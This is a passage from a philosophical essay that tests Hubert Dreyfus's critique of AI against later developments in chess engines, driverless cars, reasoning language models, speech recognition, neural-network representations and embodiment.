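A popular story, which Dennett repeated to the BBC in 2017, is that Dreyfus said computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found that the story is largely a myth. In his 1965 RAND report, Dreyfus mentioned that an early chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus did lose to an MIT program in 1967.

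Martin and Williams don't clear him completely. In 1997 Dreyfus said on television that he had held from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. The 1965 report does imply this, but it also lists chess among "uncomputable games". They reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination:

- A computer can't work through every possible game, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ of them by Claude Shannon's estimate.
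- Chess has no shortcut like the one for nim, in which players take matches from rows and whoever takes the last match wins. A nim player can win by writing the row sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in each column.
- Programmers could use rules of thumb to discard bad moves early, but Dreyfus thought that experts couldn't put what they know into such rules.

The trouble with this argument is that a program can beat people at chess without solving the game. It only has to make fewer serious mistakes than they do, and a far from complete search can be enough for that.

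In the 1991 book, Dreyfus uses chess as an example of human skill and makes no forecast about chess programs. He writes that a grandmaster can play master-level chess by responding to patterns on the board while "his deliberate, analytic mind is absorbed in something else" (p. 93). His evidence is an experiment that his brother ran with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own over a series of games.

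That evidence comes from one player, and adding numbers may not stop someone from picturing the next few moves. Later evidence is mixed. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, Dreyfus's old opponent, studied games in which Garry Kasparov played whole teams of strong players at once. He had far less time per move, but his results dropped by only about 100 rating points. However, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters blunder more often in fast games than in slow ones. Grandmasters seem to get most of their strength from recognising patterns and some of it from calculating moves.

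### Deep Blue and the networks that don't search

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that grandmasters had helped tune. Its win contradicts the brothers' 1984 forecast as they worded it, since a program that used rules from experts had surpassed those experts. The brothers could fairly respond that Deep Blue won because of its search, not its rules. Even so, it was the kind of symbol-manipulating machine that Dreyfus criticised, though its win gives no reason to think that Kasparov plays in the same way.

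Martin and Williams point out that Deep Blue also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When the current position had occurred in one of them, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen and that had led to wins. They rightly argue that Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a machine could use experts' know-how without anybody having to state it. But they go too far in comparing the stored games to an early language model, because Deep Blue could use a stored game only if exactly the same position came up again, which happens mainly in the opening.

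A neural network can respond to positions that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To choose a move, the transformer rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working through any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there.

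It was much weaker against other programs, which probably punish small tactical errors that people miss. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings are not comparable with the Lichess figure:

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 |
| The 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2299 |
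| Leela Chess Zero, position-judging network only | No | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero with 400 search simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 |

Leela's networks have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level from a single pass through its 15 layers. It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, well below grandmaster standard. The strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. Stockfish now also uses a small neural network to judge positions.

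These networks support Dreyfus's description of skill. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, argued that even tens of thousands of training cases would leave most of a network's behaviour undetermined, so two networks could agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. But chess networks trained on billions of cases handle new positions well. A machine can therefore play very strong chess by responding to the board, much as Dreyfus said grandmasters do.

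Grandmasters don't necessarily do it the same way. The brothers cite an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, and nobody could study 15 billion examples. The transformer also learned from an engine that searches, as *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes, so search contributed to its skill even though it doesn't search during play. A network may also look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined an earlier Leela network and could often tell from its internal activity which move it would play two turns later. If something similar happens in a grandmaster's head, the grandmaster might not be aware of it, and even a careful description of the experience would then leave it out.

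### Driving with nobody thinking about it

Chess has a fixed goal and a list of legal moves. Brey contrasts such games with the problem of locking the keys inside the car at the supermarket. The driver may want the keys back or may just want to get home, and a wire hanger lying in the street can become important. Driving in traffic is closer to the second kind of problem. Dreyfus lists driving to the office and brushing one's teeth among the things people do without a goal in mind (p. 93). In their 1984 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus used driving to illustrate their claim that most expertise depends on human qualities that no machine could ever mimic. They wrote that an expert's hands and feet make the decisions while his mind may be a hundred miles away.

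Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the result depends on which human drivers are considered comparable. But the gap is so large that the comparison would have to be badly wrong for human drivers to be safer, so the Dreyfus brothers' 1984 claim does not hold for driving.

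Driverless cars still make some strange mistakes. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, where one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Most drivers would understand a line of police cars at once, without having learned a rule about it, so this looks like the sort of failure Dreyfus would have expected. But human drivers whose attention is elsewhere are also a common cause of crashes. Dreyfus was describing what skilled driving is like, which is a different question from how safe it is.

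Waymo's success also only partly supports learning over rules, because its engineers combine neural networks, which recognise pedestrians and predict what they will do, with detailed maps and safety checks that people designed. The brothers were right that nobody could list the facts a driver uses to predict what a pedestrian will do, and Waymo's engineers trained networks to make that prediction.

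### Models that work things out in writing

Language models improve a great deal when they write out their reasoning before answering, although chess networks and driverless cars might suggest that trained responses have replaced explicit reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a large model some school maths problems, along with a few solved examples. It got 18 percent right when the examples contained only answers and 57 percent when they also showed the steps. Companies then began training models to reason at length by rewarding them for reaching correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, averaged 74 percent on a hard American maths exam on which its predecessor, GPT-4o, had averaged 12 percent. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

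The model writes down symbols and draws conclusions from them, which a cognitivist might take as vindication, even though no programmer wrote rules for getting from one step to the next. The trained network produces every step the same way it produces any other text. Dreyfus makes a similar claim about people. He grants that they often act deliberately, with explicit goals, but adds that to do so "we must orient ourselves in a familiar world" (p. 85). In both cases the explicit reasoning depends on abilities that nobody has spelled out. The resemblance is limited, because Dreyfus meant a world that people live in, and a language model's abilities come mostly from text.

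The size of the improvement is harder to explain with the brothers' account of skill. They thought that experts get worse when they go back to reasoning from rules. In their view, an expert with time to think may look at the situation from another angle to guard against tunnel vision, but she still relies on intuition. Reasoning models sometimes drop one approach and try another, which is a bit like this. But they also do a lot of step-by-step calculation, which the brothers associated with beginners, and this makes the models much better at mathematics.

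Written reasoning had helped much less in chess up to April 2026. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that no language model was then known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The best was OpenAI's o3, which had won an exhibition tournament in 2025. The much smaller 270-million-weight transformer had reached grandmaster level two years earlier without writing out any reasoning.

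## Speech and language: from written rules to trained networks

Reasoning models work in fluent English, which no computer could do in 1991. In chapter 12, Dreyfus makes two claims about why language was hard for machines.

Heidegger observed that people hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, not a noise that they then interpret. Dreyfus adds that anyone can turn a word into mere noise by repeating it over and over, after which it is practically impossible to rebuild the meaning. He therefore thinks Heidegger "would not be surprised" that rule-based speech recognition, which started from mere sounds, had proved much harder than engineers expected (p. 219).

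Dreyfus's other claim is that speakers don't normally pack a thought into words for someone else to unpack. When a carpenter says "Give me a lighter hammer", both people are already involved in the job. Dreyfus complains that even *Sesame Street* got this wrong, by showing the word "flower" carrying a picture from one child's head to another's. The shared background, "not being representable", can't be put into a message. People already have it from growing up in the same world, but computers don't. Dreyfus thinks this explains why there had been so little progress in programming computers to understand language (p. 221).

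### Speech recognition after the rules

In the 1970s the US Defense Department's research agency funded a five-year project on speech understanding. The most successful program, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, correctly interpreted about 95 percent of test sentences in 1976, but its vocabulary was only 1,011 words and the sentences had to fit a narrow, handwritten grammar.

At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group was already treating the problem as one of statistics. Given a recording *A*, their program looked for the words *W* that made this product largest:

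P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of those sounds if the speaker said those words, and P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound similar, so the choice between them usually depends on P(*W*). The program estimated both probabilities from recordings and text. By 1988 another Carnegie Mellon system, Sphinx, used this approach to get about 96 percent of words right from speakers whose voices were not in its training data, though again with a small vocabulary and a tight grammar.

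Dreyfus was right about the rules, but by 1991 the rule-based method he described was already being replaced. The systems that succeeded also started from mere sounds. This is consistent with what he says about hearing, since he accepts that the brain processes physical inputs and denies only that it uses anything like mental rules to do so. But it means the experience of hearing was a poor guide to where an engineer should start.

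Neural networks then made statistical speech recognition more accurate. In 2011 Microsoft researchers cut the share of words transcribed incorrectly in recorded phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, and in 2016 a Microsoft system reached 5.9 percent on a similar test, about the same as professional transcribers. In mid-2025 the best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison, averaged 5.6 percent across eight sets of English recordings. Its error rate was under 2 percent on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent on meetings.

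### The network in the footnote

Dreyfus supports his remark about the brain with a footnote on a program that had no such rules (p. 355, note 2). In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that turned English verbs into the past tense. Each of its 460 input units was connected to each of its 460 output units. Each unit stood for a combination of phonetic features in three neighbouring sounds. A verb switched on some of the input units, and the output units that came on described the sounds of its past tense.

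During training, the program compared each answer with the correct past tense. If an output unit was wrongly off, the program strengthened its connections from the active inputs, and if the unit was wrongly on, the program weakened them. Nobody stored the rule "add -ed", but because most English verbs take the same ending, training on each regular verb strengthened many of the same connections.

Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then expanded to 420, most of them regular. The network then began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children who have been saying "came" start saying "comed". Further training corrected most of these mistakes. Dreyfus reports that the network "eventually gets both regular and irregular endings right", which is roughly true of the verbs it was trained on. It did much worse on new verbs, with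 37 wrong or ambiguous answers out of 86, according to *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994).

Dreyfus's footnote doesn't mention the long rebuttal of the network that Steven Pinker and Alan Prince had published in 1988. They pointed out that it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and no answer for "jump". Because it worked only from sound, it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. It could have learned rules that no human language has, such as reversing the order of a word's sounds. It went through its childlike stage because Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly gave it many regular verbs, which doesn't happen to children.

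Dreyfus also writes that the model "makes no use of rules and features". It had no rules, but its designers had chosen the phonetic features by hand.

Most of these objections applied to that particular network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov (2018) returned to the problem with a modern network that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way. It got about 99 percent of unfamiliar regular verbs right, but that doesn't show that children learn this way. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues retrained the same kind of network from different random starting points and tested it on made-up verbs. Its answers varied a lot from run to run, and they matched people's answers less well than those of an older rule-based model.

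*Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* describes a symbolic program that learned its own rules from examples and did better than the networks of the time. Such a program doesn't need people to state what they know, which Dreyfus argues they can't do.

### What the Dreyfus brothers expected of networks

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the return of neural networks in their 1988 essay. Frank Rosenblatt had built early ones, called perceptrons, in the 1950s. He lost his funding after Minsky and Papert attacked the approach by showing that single-layer networks must be absurdly large to do some simple tasks, such as telling whether an image contains an odd number of dots. The Dreyfuses wrote that if networks with more layers succeeded, they might show that people can behave intelligently without a theory of the world. But they also thought the approach might only be getting "a deserved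 chance to fail".

Their main worry, which they raised again in 1992, was that a network's training examples don't determine how it should treat new cases. The series 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which answer is more reasonable. A designer can build her own sense of this into a network, but the network then has only the common sense she gave it for that one context. The brothers thought a network might need the brain's size, structure and initial connections to learn from its own experience to generalise as people do. It would also need human desires and emotions, and "a humanlike body" that could be injured.

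Language models get around this problem in a way the brothers didn't consider. A model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, so its examples already reflect people's sense of how to go on. It has no experience of its own to learn from, and no designer has to decide in advance what a reasonable continuation is. Companies do adjust the model afterwards, partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers. But a network with no body, and an architecture quite unlike the brain's, can now hold a sensible conversation about almost anything, so the brothers set the requirements too high, at least for language.

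### Vindicated, refuted or untouched

Readers of Dreyfus disagree about whether this success vindicates him. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* argues that it does. A symbolic program would identify a strawberry from a list of features, such as being red, dimpled and slightly conical, whereas a network learns from many examples of strawberries. The first method failed after decades of work and the second succeeded, so the essay concludes that engineers have "falsified rationalism". Dreyfus did predict that the first method would fail. But he and his brother also had doubts about networks, and a rationalist can reply that the networks found the rules themselves.

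Martin and Williams come closest to saying that language models refute Dreyfus. They argue that he would have had to revisit his critique after ChatGPT, because ChatGPT draws on recorded human know-how, as Deep Blue did with old chess games. Loyola Cortés (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión*, explains how this could work for language. People write from within a shared world, so the patterns in their writing preserve some of it, and a program that learns those patterns can pick up context and some common sense.

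Loyola Cortés relies on Heidegger's later view that language doesn't depend on the individual speaker. Dreyfus knew that Heidegger had changed his mind about this. In *Being and Time*, words attach to a significance that is already there, but Heidegger later wrote "Not true" in the margin of his own copy. Dreyfus calls the later view, that language makes significance possible, "questionable" (p. 354). If he had found that view more plausible, he might have expected more from a machine trained on text.

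The case for refutation is strongest against page 221, where Dreyfus says that programmers need to represent the background to give computers linguistic competence, and that nobody can represent it. Language models now have that competence. Asked how soon to return a gift, they give advice that depends on the occasion and on who gave it. So either a computer can represent enough of the background, or it doesn't need to represent it to use language well. Dreyfus's argument fails in both cases, but this doesn't refute his narrower claim on page 4, that people can't spell the background out. Loyola Cortés doesn't go this far, because he thinks human readers still supply the understanding.

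Others think language models do not weaken Dreyfus's argument. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that words in a model relate only to other words, while for people they belong to a world with a past, a future and things that matter. A model may therefore explain how Aristotle learned from Galileo if told that he did, even though Galileo lived about 1,900 years later. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that newer models seldom make this particular mistake, but they regard the improvement as a filter that leaves the defect in place.

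Models still make things up. Ackermann and Emanuilov give as one reason that a model can't decline to answer, because it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is also made of tokens, and companies can train models to write it. And if every improvement only hides the defect, no behaviour could be evidence against their view.

A better version of this position makes no forecast about behaviour. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) grants that models understand language abstractly, but holds that words such as "hungry" and "chair" probably mean nothing to them, because they have never been hungry or sat down after a long walk. Shakeri's objection that models don't care about anything is similar. Both points may well be true, but Dreyfus was explaining why computers lacked linguistic competence, which they now have. Schuering and Schmid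 (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, face the same difficulty. They find that AI comes close to doing what Dreyfus said it couldn't, though in an "imposter-type way", and they admit that his claims are open-ended enough to be hard to disprove.

### Whether networks represent anything

If networks succeed by using internal representations, they support Heidegger's account of skill less than Dreyfus hoped. The representations need not be the formal symbols of cognitivism, because a network could learn internal states that stand for things and still have no explicit rules for handling them.

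In 1988, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus discussed an early network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on two family trees. Some of its units had come to correspond roughly to a person's generation or nationality. The brothers replied that most of the units had no such meaning, that their activity also depended on other features, and that training on one more fact could change what a unit stood for.

Researchers have since found much clearer cases. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the numbers inside the network. With the largest model, the formula accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location among places left out of the fitting. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) treats this as evidence that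 such models contain literal world models. But the formula could be picking up information that the model never uses.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with that problem in 2025 by changing the internal states. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had trained a second network to imitate the model using parts that were easier to interpret, and with it they found activity for "Texas" between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" activity with the activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

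The model uses its internal representation of Texas to reach a conclusion. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, though Davies himself denied that neural networks could have it. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the argument, Davies requires internal structure that can be described in terms of meaning and that plays a systematic causal role. The swap from Texas to California is the sort of evidence needed to show such structure.

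Dreyfus was right that a machine can use language without anyone giving it formal representations. But such a machine seems to contain many representations of another kind, so he can't use the success of networks as evidence that skill works without any. It doesn't follow that people have them too.

### A body or a community

The sociologist Harry Collins shared Dreyfus's doubts about rule-based AI but thought Dreyfus overstated the importance of the body. In *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net* (2017), Collins argues that if intelligence depended on having much of a body, physically disabled people would be stupid. In his view, a computer needs to take part in social life, which it can do through language.

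Collins had used the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands, and she had learned about the world largely from books others read to her, yet she spoke fluently and intelligently. Dreyfus had already answered this example in 1992, when Lenat's side raised it. He said Madeleine still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world, so she could empathise with other people.

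In 2006 Collins tested his view on himself. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves but had never done their work. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to tell who was who. Seven couldn't, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. Dreyfus objected in 2007 that a person might learn to talk like a surgeon and still not understand surgery, because they couldn't tell one cut from another. According to Collins's *Interactional Imogen* (2020), Dreyfus thought only someone very good at a practice could understand it, while Collins thought the world would make no sense if that were so.

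Language models are a cleaner test than Madeleine because they have no body. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. This supports Collins against Dreyfus, but Collins hadn't expected it. According to Baum's (2020) review of one of his books, Collins thought deep learning was fundamentally incapable of human-level language.

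Collins now argues that models lack access to part of a community's conversation. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne describe how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on what specialists say to one another in small groups, which models can't read. To close this gap, a model would need access to those conversations rather than a body.

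The body seems to matter more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* tested T5, an older model trained only on text. T5's answers about animals' size, weight and shape fitted human judgements, but those about colour didn't. Blind and sighted adults also differ most on animals' colours, although both understand the language.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023) compared people's ratings of words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The final version, which Qihui Xu and colleagues published in 2025, covered about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, less close on the senses, and least close on which parts of the body people use with a thing. Models also trained on images came closer to people on vision. These models are old now, but Dreyfus would have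 expected the largest gap to be in knowledge of bodily action.

The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* argued in 2023 that a model without hands can't work out for itself that a paper map could be used to fan a flame. Google tested a very similar case that year with RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and then on data from robots. When asked which of the objects in front of it could serve as an improvised hammer, RT-2 chose a rock. It could pick up the rock only because people had spent 17 months guiding robots through such movements, and the test didn't require it to hammer anything.
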